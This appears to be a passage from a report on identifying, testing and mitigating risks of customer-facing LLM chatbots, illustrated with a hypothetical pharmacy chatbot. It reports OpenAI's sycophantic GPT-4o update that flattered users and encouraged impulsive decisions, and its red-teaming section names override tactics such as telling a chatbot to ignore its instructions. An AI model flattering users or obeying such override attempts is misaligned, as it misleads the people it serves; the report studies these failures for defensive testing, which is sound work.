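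Tang and colleagues compared RiskLens with a search based on wording alone, using 50 products that were not in RiskLens's training data. GPT-4o rated the incident from RiskLens as the more relevant of the two in 212 of 246 pairs, or 86%. On 150 later products, the share was 85%. These results are weaker than they look because RiskLens was trained on relevance ratings from GPT-4o, so it succeeded partly by learning to match GPT-4o's ratings. One of the researchers also judged 50 of the pairs and agreed with GPT-4o on 86% of them, which helps, although an outsider would have been a better check.

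Tang and colleagues also asked 21 people, mainly graduate students and researchers, to draw how they would assess the risks of a product, use RiskLens and then revise the drawing. The participants rated their revised plans higher on all eleven scales, from clarity to confidence. The study had no control group, so the extra time spent thinking might explain some or all of the improvement. Tang and colleagues then used the participants' comments to add 13 features, such as existing safeguards and vulnerable groups. The new version won 91% of comparisons, but the judging criteria were also new and drew on the same comments.

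None of these tests shows whether the incidents RiskLens recommends later happen to the products. Tang and colleagues had incidents from the twenty months after their first collection, so it might be possible to check how many of these an assessor could have predicted from the earlier ones. That would test foresight much better than asking GPT-4o which incidents look relevant.

An incident database would be unlikely to contain anything like the pharmacy's missing headings, because the customers affected don't know that anything went wrong.

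### Questions that link a use to its risks

A team can also identify risks by answering questions about its own product. Piorkowski, Richards and colleagues (2025) argue in *Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses* that which risks matter depends on how a model is used. Hallucination is a serious problem when summarizing search results but may be harmless when brainstorming a novel. Lists of AI risks, some with more than a thousand entries, rarely help a team tell which risks apply to its product.

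Their answer is to attach each risk to the thing it comes from, such as the use, the context, the model, its training data or the prompt, and to ask about it when the person who knows is still around. By "prompt" they mean everything the model receives as input, so the pharmacy's retrieved passages would belong there. For the pharmacy, a few such questions might look like this:

| Question | Answer | Risk to look into | Who knows |
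|---|---|---|---|
| What will people do with the output? | Decide whether to take a medicine | False or incomplete advice | Chain's pharmacists |
| Who can write to the chatbot? | Anyone, including children | Emergencies, manipulation | Chain's online manager |
| What text does the software add to the prompt? | Passages cut from the medicine pages | Passages that are outdated or about something else | Contractor |
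| How did the supplier test the model? | General benchmarks | Weakness on questions about medicines | AI company |

Asking the contractor the question about added text before the contract ended might have uncovered the missing headings. Attaching risks to parts also saves work. If the chain later used the same model for staff training, it could keep its answers about the model and redo only those about the use and its context.

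Piorkowski and colleagues present an initial design and illustrate it with one use and a small subset of risks, so it is still unknown how many failures the design would help a real team find. The Inter-Parliamentary Union also publishes a question set for each phase of an AI project, and a United Nations crime research institute publishes one for police use of AI.

*AI Mismatches* (2025) recommends starting even earlier, before anyone builds anything, by asking how well the AI would have to perform to be useful and avoid harm, and how well it can realistically perform given the data and the difficulty of the task. A chatbot that gets opening hours right 98% of the time is probably good enough. If it were equally accurate about medicines in pregnancy, it would get four of the pharmacy's 200 monthly questions on the subject wrong, which might persuade the chain to drop the idea before spending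 any money.

Microsoft's Playbook is an earlier tool of this type. Before ChatGPT existed, Hong, Fourney and colleagues interviewed 12 people who worked on language products at a large technology company, and the Playbook grew out of those interviews (*Planning for Natural Language Failures with the AI Playbook*, 2021). They found that teams often did no prototyping, or tried out only ideal scenarios, because they lacked tools and had tight deadlines. With the Playbook, a team answers a few questions about its planned product and gets a list of likely successes and failures, with advice on how to simulate them with little effort. For instance, a colleague could play the chatbot and deliberately misunderstand a test user, so that the team sees whether the user can recover.

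Hong, Fourney and colleagues concluded that the Playbook could get teams to plan for failures as well as successes, and could give designers, data scientists and engineers a common way to describe them. The finding about deadlines may be more lasting, since teams need time to read a list of failures even when it is free.

### Premortems

The simplest technique is the premortem, which needs no software and which the psychologist Gary Klein popularised in 2007. The leader asks the team to imagine that the project has failed spectacularly. Working alone, everyone writes down reasons for the failure, including any they would normally be too polite to mention. Each person then reads out one reason at a time until the team has recorded them all, and the project manager uses the list to improve the plan. In one of Klein's examples, a team was building software for planning air campaigns, and a member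 who had said little until then pointed out that it would not run efficiently on the laptops used in the field.

Advocates of the premortem often say that it makes people 30% better at identifying what will go wrong. Collins, in *The premortem*, traces the figure to a 1989 experiment by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. They asked people to explain an event either as something that had certainly happened or as something that might. Those who took it as certain gave about 30% more reasons, but the researchers did not assess the quality of those reasons. Klein's article described the result as a greater ability to "correctly identify" reasons, and people now repeat that version. The effect's name, "prospective hindsight", is also slightly misleading, because certainty made more difference than whether the event was in the past or the future.

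Better evidence came later, from a 2016 experiment that Collins describes. Working in teams of four to six, 101 experienced programme managers and engineers had 45 minutes to find the risks in adding a new type of fuse to a torpedo. Some teams brainstormed and others held a premortem. A panel that did not know which method each team had used judged that the premortem teams had found more risks that were both creative and plausible. The scenario came from a real project, so the panel could also check the lists against surprises that had occurred, and the premortem teams had listed more of them. The tests of RiskLens and the AI brainstorming assistant had no real outcomes to check against.

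Premortems also make people less sure of their plans. In a 2010 study of 178 students assessing a plan for a flu lockdown, a premortem reduced confidence about twice as much as listing pros and cons. *Premortem* (Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, 2020) found a similar drop among 53 students. Its second experiment, with 43, found no significant difference between premortems done alone and those done in a group. A small deployer might therefore benefit from a premortem even if only two people can attend.

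Lower confidence does not necessarily lead to better plans. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) reports four studies with 2,345 people, who predicted basketball and American football results, set health goals or solved anagrams. The premortem made them less overconfident, but they tended to blame their imagined failure on things outside their control, like the weather or bad luck, and they were no more likely to do anything about it. These were individuals thinking about their own performance, so a team reviewing a product may behave differently. Still, everyone at the pharmacy's premortem could easily blame the chatbot's imagined failure on the AI company changing the model, which is also outside their control.

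The chain could guard against this by asking each person for at least one cause within their own control. The developer who wrote the loading script, for example, would then have to list a cause involving that script.

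## Testing whether the listed failures happen

Every entry on an FMEA worksheet or a premortem list is a guess about how the chatbot might fail. Once the chatbot exists, the team can check many of these guesses by asking it questions that might trigger the failures and counting the bad answers.

### Turning a worry into a test

To test a listed failure, the team has to choose a scenario, the behaviour it expects, a rule for passing and a number of repeats. In the top row of the pharmacy's worksheet, the search returns a passage about the wrong medicine. A test for that might look like this:

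- **Scenario.** A pregnant customer asks whether to keep taking a medicine. The team writes versions for many different medicines, some with the name misspelt and some with the pregnancy mentioned only in a second message.
- **Expected behaviour.** If the medicine can injure a foetus, the chatbot tells the customer to contact a doctor or pharmacist straight away.
- **Pass rule.** An answer fails if it says or implies that a dangerous medicine is safe. A clumsy or long-winded answer passes.
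- **Repeats.** The team runs each version several times, because a language model can answer the same question differently each time.

The same answers can get very different results under different pass rules. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a study by Forum AI in which 90% of four chatbots' answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, but only about 36% contained a factual error. The pharmacy chain should set its rule before it sees any answers, or it will be tempted to choose one that excuses them.

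### What 300 clean trials prove

Suppose the team runs 300 trials and none fails. If the true failure rate were 1 in 100, the chance of 300 passes in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So the team can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 1 in 100. For other numbers of trials with no failures, this upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of trials.

A rate of 1 in 100 would mean 10,000 failures in a million conversations of the kind tested. At the pharmacy, which gets 200 questions a month about medicines in pregnancy, that rate would mean two dangerous answers a month. The team would need about 30,000 trials without a failure to be equally confident that the rate is below 1 in 10,000.

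A test of this size could easily miss the pharmacy's actual fault. In the invented figures from earlier, the search picks the wrong medicine for one pregnancy question in ten, but only one question in 200 gets a dangerous answer. A test with 300 questions in the same mix would have a 22% chance of finding no dangerous answers. If the team checked the passages the search returned instead of the final answers, 29 pregnancy questions would give it a 95% chance of catching the fault.

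Singapore's government has encouraged this kind of testing. In 2025, its Infocomm Media Development Authority drafted a starter kit for testing language-model applications for risks such as hallucination, undesirable content, leaked data and hostile prompts. In a related pilot, organisations that had deployed such applications worked with specialist testing firms. One lesson was that testing only the final output may not be enough, as the pharmacy's search illustrates.

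The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Asking about benazepril 300 times is a much weaker test than asking about 300 different medicines.

### Repeating and rewording

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Google researchers Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured how much repeating and rewording a question matters. They used 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in 136 groups of four, each with an original and three close variants. Eighteen models answered every question six times. From these results, the researchers calculated how often a model would get all 16 answers right if asked each question in a group four times.

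The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but averaged only 85.8% when all 16 answers to a question had to be right. Small gaps between models also widened. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 trailed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on single tries and by 29.4 points when all 16 answers had to be right.

GPT-6.2 Astra got the same few questions wrong nearly every time. It was right 97.8% of the time on a single try, so if its errors had fallen at random, it would have got all 16 answers right in about 70% of the groups. It did so in 92.4%. Testers learn little by repeating a question to a model like that, and they learn more by rewording it. Other models also gave different answers to the same question. On average, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model always got wrong and half from questions it got wrong only sometimes.

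These rates overstate how often the models would fail on ordinary questions, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model had already got wrong. About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading pictures, which the pharmacy's chatbot never receives. But even on text-only groups, the top nine models scored only 83% to 97% for consistency. When one of the leading models got a question wrong, it usually failed on only one version and answered the other three correctly every time. If the pharmacy chain tested only one wording of the benazepril question, it could easily pick one that the chatbot answers correctly.

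### Simulated patients and a model as judge

Thirty thousand test conversations are too many for staff to hold or read. Ufonia, a company whose chatbot Dora phones patients before and after operations, uses language models for both jobs. *MATRIX* (Lim, He and colleagues, 2025) describes Ufonia's system, which combines a library of hazards, a simulated patient and an automated judge.

AI developers, a clinician and a safety practitioner built the library in workshops, using SHARD's guide words. They listed 17 types of patient input, such as small talk or a report of an emergency, and 28 behaviours they expected from the chatbot in response. They identified 40 hazardous scenarios by asking how each behaviour could go wrong. In testing, one language model plays the patient in a scenario, and another checks the conversation for hazards.

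To test the judge, Lim and colleagues generated 80 safe dialogues, covering ten medical specialties and eight types of patient input. They then had OpenAI's o1 model write hazards into two further versions of each, which made 240 dialogues in all. Ten clinicians each labelled the 24 dialogues from one specialty, and six language models labelled all 240. These are the results for the clinicians and three of the models:

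| Judge | Hazardous dialogues caught (sensitivity) | Safe dialogues passed (specificity) |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 95% | 84% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.9% | 84% |
| GPT-4.1 | 92% | 93% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80% | 95% |

Lim and colleagues chose Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge because it missed almost no hazards. Its false alarms would matter more in practice than in this test, where two-thirds of the dialogues were hazardous. In a batch of 10,000 dialogues with 100 hazardous ones, a judge with these rates would catch nearly all 100 but also flag about 1,580 safe ones, so someone would have to read about 17 flagged dialogues to find each real hazard. Ufonia prefers false alarms to misses, which makes sense as long as the readers stay attentive.

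The near-perfect sensitivity probably won't carry over to real conversations. The dialogues were synthetic, and hazards inserted by one language model may be easier for another to spot than a chatbot's own mistakes. Lim and colleagues also picked the judge that scored best on these same 240 dialogues, which inflates its score a little. Only one clinician read each dialogue, so the study can't show how often clinicians would disagree. Eight of the twelve researchers were affiliated with Ufonia, which has a commercial interest in showing that this kind of testing works.

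Lim and colleagues then tested five models as the clinical chatbot. Each faced 14 hazards in ten specialties, three times each, which made 420 dialogues per model and 2,100 in all. The share of dialogues that passed was:

- Gemini 2.5 Pro, 69%
- Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 64%
- GPT-4o, 61%
- Llama 3 70B, 47%
- Llama 3 8B, 20%

The models did worst on emergencies, correctly handling 18% of those within the chatbot's scope and 33% of those outside it. They did best at not pretending to be human, with 81%.

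The overall scores are probably too low. If the judge wrongly fails 16% of safe dialogues, as it did in the first test, even a flawless chatbot would score only about 84%. But false alarms can't explain a score of 18% on emergencies. The ranking is also questionable, because Gemini 2.5 Pro was the judge and also had the highest score. All five models are now old, and current ones may do much better.

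Even 2,100 dialogues provide little evidence about rare failures. Each model was tested on each hazard only 30 times, so a model that passed every test on one hazard could still have a failure rate of almost one in ten on it.

Lim and colleagues also checked whether the simulated patients were realistic. Thirteen members of the public compared simulated conversations with transcripts of real consultations, without knowing which were which. In three of four comparisons, most of them thought the simulated conversation was more realistic. But a simulated patient can sound convincing and still tell the chatbot things that a real patient would leave out.

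### What real people leave out

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues compared simulated patients with real people. They gave 1,298 adults in the UK written medical scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. They asked the participants what might be wrong and what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some participants consulted GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge.

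The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models, and then ran the experiment again with a language model playing the participant:

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated participant with a model | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| Real participant with a model | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

Participants with a model were no better than the control group at choosing what to do, and they were worse at naming a relevant condition.

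Information got lost in both directions between participants and models. In 16 of 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the participant's first message left out part of what the model needed. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of all conversations. But they usually mentioned wrong ones too, and participants often couldn't tell which to believe. The models were also inconsistent. Two participants described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

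The simulated participants were a poor guide to how real people performed. Their success at naming conditions in a scenario was unrelated to real people's success in the same scenario, and their success at choosing a course of action was only weakly related. The simulated participants were also too uniform, choosing the right course of action either every time or never in 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario.

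The participants were acting out a written case, so they may have tried less hard or panicked less than someone in pain. The models date from 2024. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to have more medical knowledge but doubt this will necessarily help, since the problems arose mostly in the conversations between participants and models.

At the pharmacy, a tester who knows about the benazepril danger will naturally mention both the medicine and the pregnancy. A real customer might ask only whether she can take benazepril with ginger tablets for nausea. The chain could find out how customers would phrase the question by asking a few dozen people to play such a customer in their own words.

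Ufonia also tests its chatbot outside simulation. In a talk described in AI Engineer's *Shipping AI to a Million Patients Without an A/B Test* (2026), Jared Joselowitz, one of the researchers behind MATRIX, says a new version has to pass in simulation, then in tests with people, then in calls with real patients under clinical supervision, before it works more independently. The talk also covers failures that a text simulation can't reproduce. For example, a patient on the phone may interrupt halfway through a piece of safety advice to ask a question, and the chatbot may answer it without finishing the advice.

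### Two thousand conversations about Parkinson's disease

A study of a chatbot in public use shows what problems can remain after informal testing. A German patients' foundation launched the chatbot, jAImes, in November 2025 to answer questions about Parkinson's disease from 221 selected documents. Like the pharmacy chatbot, it has a document search and rules for emergencies. *Real-world use and evaluation of a generative AI chatbot for Parkinson's disease* (Lange, Mardi and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 2,035 conversations from the chatbot's first 129 days.

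A separate language model rated 88.6% of the conversations as good and 0.4% as inadequate. It also flagged some conversations for people to read. These conversations and complaints from users led neurologists to five critical failures. Three involved users who wrote about suicide. In two of these, the chatbot gave emergency contacts but otherwise departed from its crisis procedure. In the third, someone wrote about suicide shortly after their diagnosis, and the chatbot offered no crisis contacts or direct support.

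The neurologists then read 100 randomly chosen conversations that the model had rated as good, and found critical errors in four, all about medicines. In one, the chatbot recommended an inappropriate drug for dementia in Parkinson's disease, and in another it mistook a levodopa preparation for selegiline. The pharmacy's confusion of benazepril with Benadryl is the same kind of error.

Only 100 conversations were sampled, so the 4% rate of critical errors has a 95% confidence interval from 1.6% to 9.8%. If that rate held for all 1,803 conversations rated as good, about 72 would contain a critical error, though the number could plausibly be from 29 to 177. None of the 100 involved a mishandled crisis, but this offers little reassurance because crises are rare. Lange and colleagues say that a sample this size is too small to establish how often the rating model misses mishandled crises.

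These misses are a reason to be cautious about automated judges, including the one in MATRIX. The two aren't directly comparable, since they used different models and instructions. But a judge can detect an ignored emergency from the transcript, while it needs outside knowledge to detect that the chatbot has the wrong drug. The pharmacy chain should have its pharmacists read a random sample of the answers that an automated judge passes, as well as the ones it fails.

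Some of the researchers had a stake in the result, including the chatbot's developer and the president of the foundation, although neither helped decide which failures were critical. To their credit, they published the missed suicide message.

### Testing the chatbot that people use

A test can also go wrong when the testers examine something slightly different from the product. Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, researchers working for a nonprofit organisation asked seven chatbots questions that voters commonly ask. Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner (2026) report in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that 13.9% of the answers about how to vote in an October sample were wrong or outdated, and that 5.9% could have led someone to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. One in three of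 Claude's answers to these questions was wrong or outdated, compared with one in four of Microsoft Copilot's and one in ten of ChatGPT's.

Claude's figure may not reflect what voters saw. In *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, McQue (2026) reported for the US broadcaster NPR that part of the test used Anthropic's developer interface, where Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit said it got comparable results on the web version, which weakens the objection. Researchers who tested five models on election questions in 2024 also used developer interfaces, and warned in the Las Vegas Sun that these don't always give the same answers as the public chatbots.

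The pharmacy's contractor could make the same mistake, because it is much easier to send questions straight to the model than to type them into the website. That would bypass the filters, the chain's instructions and the hand-over to a pharmacist. Such a test helps show what the model does by itself, but the chain also needs to test the whole chatbot with its final settings.

The election study did two other things worth copying. The researchers took their questions word for word from Google's most common search suggestions, so they didn't have to guess how voters would phrase them. They also asked some questions in Spanish. The chatbots gave no usable answer to 32% of the Spanish voting questions, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. The pharmacy chain could use a similar comparison to find out whether customers with little English get worse help, one of the losses on its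 STPA list.

### Red-teaming

In red-teaming, testers deliberately try to make a system fail. With the pharmacy's chatbot, they might claim to be a doctor, ask for a stranger's prescription or tell it to ignore its instructions. The method suits failures that need a hostile or inventive user, such as the Chevrolet dealer's chatbot agreeing to sell a car for one dollar. Automated tools such as Garak, which is free, can do some of this testing by sending a chatbot batches of prompts meant to make it fail and checking the replies for signs of failure.

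A successful attack proves that a failure is possible but not how often it will happen, because people trying to break a chatbot don't behave like its customers. An unsuccessful attack doesn't prove that the failure is impossible, since another tester might have found the words that cause it.

Red-teaming can also lead testers to focus on attackers and miss failures that other users run into. Before jAImes went public, clinicians tested it informally for about six months, including by trying to get around its safety rules. Lange and colleagues report that this testing detected none of the failures they later confirmed. Only one of the nine critical failures looked like the result of an attack. The other eight happened when people asked about drugs or a clinical trial, or wrote about suicide. The researchers acknowledge that more systematic testing might have found some of the failures, so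 the case is stronger evidence against informal testing than against red-teaming in general.

### A risk score from test results

Managers often want one number instead of a long list of failed prompts. Pinacho-Davidson, Gutierrez and colleagues (2025), in *A Proposal for Evaluating the Operational Risk for ChatBots*, offer a formula that turns Garak's results into scores from 0 to 10. A chatbot gets one score for risk to the organisation running it, one for risk to users and one for risk to other people. In simplified form, each score is:

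**10 × share of prompts that cause a failure × difficulty × industry or age of users**

The formula uses the test with the worst result in each category and caps the score at 10. Failures that take less skill to trigger count for more. The difficulty factor is 1.1 if the chatbot misbehaves without any encouragement, 0.77 if the user asks it to, and 0.44 if the user needs an advanced trick. For misinformation, the last factor depends on the users' age. It is 1 for a chatbot that serves all ages, 1.5 for users under 18 or over 65, and 0.5 for those aged 18 to 29.

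Suppose the pharmacy's chatbot gives false information in 10% of tests without any encouragement. For customers of all ages, misinformation would score 10 × 0.1 × 1.1 × 1, or 1.1. For customers aged 18 to 29, the formula would halve the score to 0.55, even though this group includes many of the customers most at risk. The age factor reflects research on who spreads false news and the need to protect children, neither of which relates to pregnancy.

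The formula for risk to users also appears to contain a mistake. It takes the lower of the scores for misinformation and inappropriate language, but according to the accompanying text it should take the higher. With the printed formula, a chatbot that was always polite would get a risk score of zero no matter how much false advice it gave.

Pinacho-Davidson and colleagues tried the formula on a chatbot that answers questions about a university's rules, using three small language models. Requests to write scam messages succeeded in 62% to 99% of attempts, depending on the model and settings. Yet the score for risk to other people was only 2.5 to 3.0, which is low on their scale. This seems to be mainly because the formula treats education as a low-impact industry, partly because data breaches cost less there. Scam victims can be anyone, so the university's own costs are a poor measure of the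 harm.

The formula's inputs are more useful than its output. If the contractor repaired the document store, the pharmacy chain could rerun the same prompts and see whether the share of failures had dropped, without deciding how much a customer's age should count.

### An update that passed its tests

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. The update had done well in testing but turned out to be sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI withdrew it within days. The company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives its account of what went wrong.

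The update combined several changes to how OpenAI trained the model, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. In an early assessment, OpenAI said that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, including those of the model's behaviour. A small number of users tried the update in a live comparison and seemed to like it. Some expert testers, who talk to each new model at length, said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. But OpenAI had not specifically asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style.

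None of the tests that OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. Staff had been discussing the risk for some time, and the company's published guidelines for its models discouraged the behaviour. OpenAI had therefore foreseen the failure, in the sense used earlier, but nobody had written a test for it. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mainly with malicious users, whereas this failure occurred with users who had done nothing wrong.

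OpenAI released the update because its numbers were good, although a few testers were uneasy about it. It later described this decision as "the wrong call". The update reached all users by Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

A bigger trial with the same measure might not have helped, because people often like being agreed with. The pharmacy's online manager has a similar problem with the chatbot's average satisfaction score, since a pregnant customer who reads that her tablets are safe will probably be pleased even if they aren't.

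It is harder to say how much weight testers' instincts deserve, because OpenAI's account covers a single launch and omits how often testers had felt uneasy about an update that turned out to be fine. The company nevertheless said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the metrics looked good.

A team can also write a new test when someone feels uneasy about the chatbot. If one of the chain's pharmacists found it "a bit too reassuring", the team could have testers insist that a dangerous medicine is safe, then count how often the chatbot agrees.

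## Choosing measures and deciding whether to release

Once tests have shown which failures happen, the team has to choose measures against them. Somebody then has to decide whether the remaining risk is low enough to release the chatbot.

### From no chatbot to a warning

Some measures depend much more than others on a person or a model doing the right thing at the right moment. Workplace safety specialists have long ranked measures with this in mind, from removing a danger altogether down to giving workers protective clothing. For the pharmacy's confusion of benazepril with Benadryl, the order might look like this:

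| Measure | At the pharmacy | Works only if |
|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | A web page gives branch hours and a pharmacist's phone number | Customers find the page and phone |
| Narrower task | Chatbot handles opening hours and orders, and passes questions about medicines to a pharmacist | Software recognises a question about a medicine |
| Engineered barrier | Search discards any passage that does not name the medicine in the question | Contractor's list of medicine names is complete |
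| Person in the loop | A pharmacist approves every answer about a medicine before the customer sees it | Pharmacist has time to read it properly |
| Warning | "Answers may be wrong. Ask a pharmacist." | Customer reads it and acts on it |

People use "guardrail" for almost any of these measures, from a filter to a sentence in the system prompt, so "we have guardrails" could describe the third row of the table or the fifth. The University of York's white paper *AI Guardrails* (2024) questions whether the idea is too simple and looks to safety engineering for more specific ways to control risk.

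Not using a chatbot removes every failure on the worksheet, but this option is easy to overlook because a team usually starts work after somebody has decided to have one. The fair comparison is with what customers would do without the chatbot. Some would phone the branch, but at eleven at night others would ask a general-purpose chatbot that has no pharmacist supporting it.

Narrowing the task also requires an engineered barrier, in this case software that catches medicine questions before they reach the model. If the chain only deletes its medicine pages, the model can still answer from its training, and if the chain only instructs the model to avoid the subject, a persistent customer may still get it to answer.

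The first four rows list prevention measures. A warning is a mitigation measure, because it makes the customer less likely to rely on the answer without changing the answer itself. Before launch, the pharmacy could add a second mitigation measure by inviting anyone who asks about a medicine to leave a phone number, so that staff can call to correct a wrong answer.

How much protection a system needs depends on the stakes. Gutfraind and Bier (2025), in *From nuclear safety to LLM security*, advise teams to consider how bad a failure would be, what resources they have and whether anyone might attack the system. A low-stakes reporting tool for trained staff may need only good basic design, such as limits on access. For higher-stakes systems, they add measures such as an incident-response unit and automatic detection of odd behaviour. A chatbot that answers the public's questions about medicines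 is clearly a higher-stakes system.

Gutfraind and Bier draw on a catalogue of more than 100 strategies from nuclear engineering, medicine and other fields. They chose strategies that work without estimates of probability, which suits a new chatbot because nobody has reliable estimates for it. The evidence for the catalogue is thin. In one project to reduce hallucinations in a system with document search, reviewers judged 15% of the strategies highly promising and new to the project, but nobody had yet measured a drop in hallucinations.

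### Layers that fail together

Because any single measure can fail, engineers combine several. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) describes the layers AI companies have settled on, including checks on the user's message, routing of risky requests, checks on the output and continuous red-teaming. The paper adds that these layers reduce risk but rarely guarantee safety, because the evidence for them comes mainly from tests.

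Suppose the pharmacy's chatbot drafts 1,000 dangerous answers and each of two filters misses 10% of them. If the filters' mistakes are unrelated, about 10 answers will get past both (1,000 × 0.1 × 0.1). If the second filter misses half of what the first one missed, 50 will get through. If the filters miss exactly the same answers, 100 will get through, and the second filter adds nothing. The chain can measure this overlap by giving both filters the same test answers and counting how many both miss.

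The pharmacy's model and output filter count as one layer, because both rely on the same retrieved passage. A second layer would add more protection if it didn't rely on that passage. For example, the chain's pharmacists could keep a list of medicines that are dangerous in pregnancy, and software could send a fixed message whenever a question mentioned both pregnancy and a medicine on the list.

Gutfraind and Bier similarly suggest using several different kinds of filter and designing the system to fall back to a safe state, such as handing over to a person, when something unusual happens. In *Preventing Another Tessa*, a paper about a failed chatbot for people with eating disorders, Reddy and Reddy (2025) advise that the model judging the answers come from a different family than the model writing them, so that the two are less likely to share a weakness.

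Reddy and Reddy's own cheaper design partly gives up that advantage. To save time and money, it has one model write the answer and then, in the same call, add a verdict on whether the answer is safe. A model that gives unsafe advice to count calories may well also label that advice safe. They keep one layer that would fail for other reasons, a plain software scan for calorie figures and dieting terms. If the verdict is missing or unreadable, the system shows no answer. They report that the design caught every unsafe prompt in their tests, but the prompts were synthetic.

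### What a filter can guarantee

A deployer might hope that enough engineering would eventually produce a perfect filter. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, prove that for some rules it can't. By a perfect filter they mean one that blocks every forbidden answer and passes every permitted one. (Either half is easy alone, since a filter that blocks everything never lets a forbidden answer through.)

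They show that, for a model that can produce any text at all, a perfect filter exists only if the rule is *decidable*, meaning that some procedure always finishes and correctly settles whether a text breaks the rule. The argument runs in both directions:

1. If such a procedure exists, the team can use it as the filter.
2. If a perfect filter exists, it provides such a procedure. To settle whether a text breaks the rule, search through prompts until the model produces that text, then see whether the filter blocks it.

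A filter can perfectly enforce the rule "Never show a 16-digit number," but not "Never state anything false," because mathematicians have proved that no procedure can determine the truth of every statement about whole numbers. Any filter for such a rule makes infinitely many mistakes, because if it made only a finite number, the team could list them as exceptions and have a perfect filter, which is impossible.

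Amer and colleagues stress that they prove no minimum error rate. Infinitely many mistakes among infinitely many texts can still be rare in practice. A perfect filter is possible in principle if answers have a maximum length, as the pharmacy's could, but it might need a list of every possible answer, which nobody could compile.

Their practical advice is sound even without the theorem. They recommend that a rule about meaning state how many errors are tolerable and under what conditions. When a rule must hold every time, they prefer controlling actions to judging text. For example, the pharmacy can guarantee that the prescription tool releases no record unless the order number and date of birth match, but it can't guarantee that its chatbot will never say anything misleading about a prescription.

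Amer and colleagues also warn that blocking more answers does not always make people safer. If the pharmacy's filter blocked every answer that mentioned an overdose, it would also block instructions to call an ambulance.

### Users in distress

Messages from people in danger need a response even if the chatbot has another purpose. UNICEF's *Safer Chatbots*, a summary guide for chatbots without AI, covers four measures for children and young people:

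- The software looks for keywords that suggest a high-risk situation.
- Users can type a "safe word" at any time to get help.
- The chatbot replies with compassionate messages that people have written in advance.
- The messages include contact details for reliable services.

The longer guide, UNICEF's *Safer chatbots* (2022), sets out the work in six steps. The team assesses how its chatbot currently responds to users in distress, finds people who can help, holds a workshop with them, identifies services to refer users to, chooses the keywords and replies, and makes the technical changes. UNICEF tried the approach with chatbots in countries including Tanzania, Uganda and Bulgaria. It calls keyword detection imperfect but "better than no detection at all".

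Keywords would catch the message "I've taken an overdose" to the pharmacy chatbot, which the worksheet's hand-over rule ignored. They would probably miss "my son has swallowed the whole packet". A language model might recognise that message, so the two methods work well together, but the model shouldn't be used alone. *SAFE-Teen* (2026), which tested chatbots in mental-health conversations with adolescents, found that without special instructions about teenage users, they failed in 52% of the cases where the signs of suicide risk were indirect.

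These two layers can fail together. An English keyword list won't catch messages written in another language, and the model may also be weaker in languages that were rare in its training data.

### Advisy's 25 risks

Child Rights Connect runs a chatbot called Advisy for child human rights defenders, such as children who organise a protest or document abuses. The organisation's website had a large collection of child-friendly resources, but children had trouble finding specific answers in it. A digital consultant built Advisy on the commercial platform Chatbase, and the organisation's Child Safeguarding Officer supervised the work. Anyone can use the chatbot without an account.

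Child Rights Connect's *Advisy Risk Assessment & Mitigation* (2026) describes 25 risks and lists measures to prevent and mitigate each. It draws on UNICEF's guidance on AI and children. The stakes are high because a child who believes the chatbot's account of the right to protest may end up in detention.

Risk 13 is that the chatbot makes up an organisation, a hotline or a legal protection, and a child in a crisis relies on it. The main prevention measure is a closed collection of documents. Child Rights Connect says the chatbot draws only on these documents and cannot "generate information from its general training". That claim is too strong, because a language model uses its training to write every sentence, and the documents only influence what it writes. The Parkinson's chatbot jAImes also answered from selected documents and still recommended an inappropriate drug.

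The other prevention measures are training the chatbot to name only organisations in its documents, to cite its sources and to admit when it doesn't know. The mitigation list includes a disclaimer, a thumbs-down button and staff who read conversations. It also includes checking that every organisation is still active and checking answers in less common languages, but these are really prevention measures. Very little on the list would limit the harm once a child has written to an organisation that doesn't exist.

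A useful engineered barrier would be software that checks each answer before it appears and removes any phone number, email address or web link that isn't in the documents. Reviewers already look for unknown organisations, but only after children have read the answers.

Risks 9 and 10 concern a child who reports threats or persecution because of their activism. Standard safety replies can be dangerous here. Tips on anxiety don't address the danger to a child who is being followed by plainclothes police, and contacting the authorities could make things worse if they are the threat. A "trusted adult" may also be at risk or complicit.

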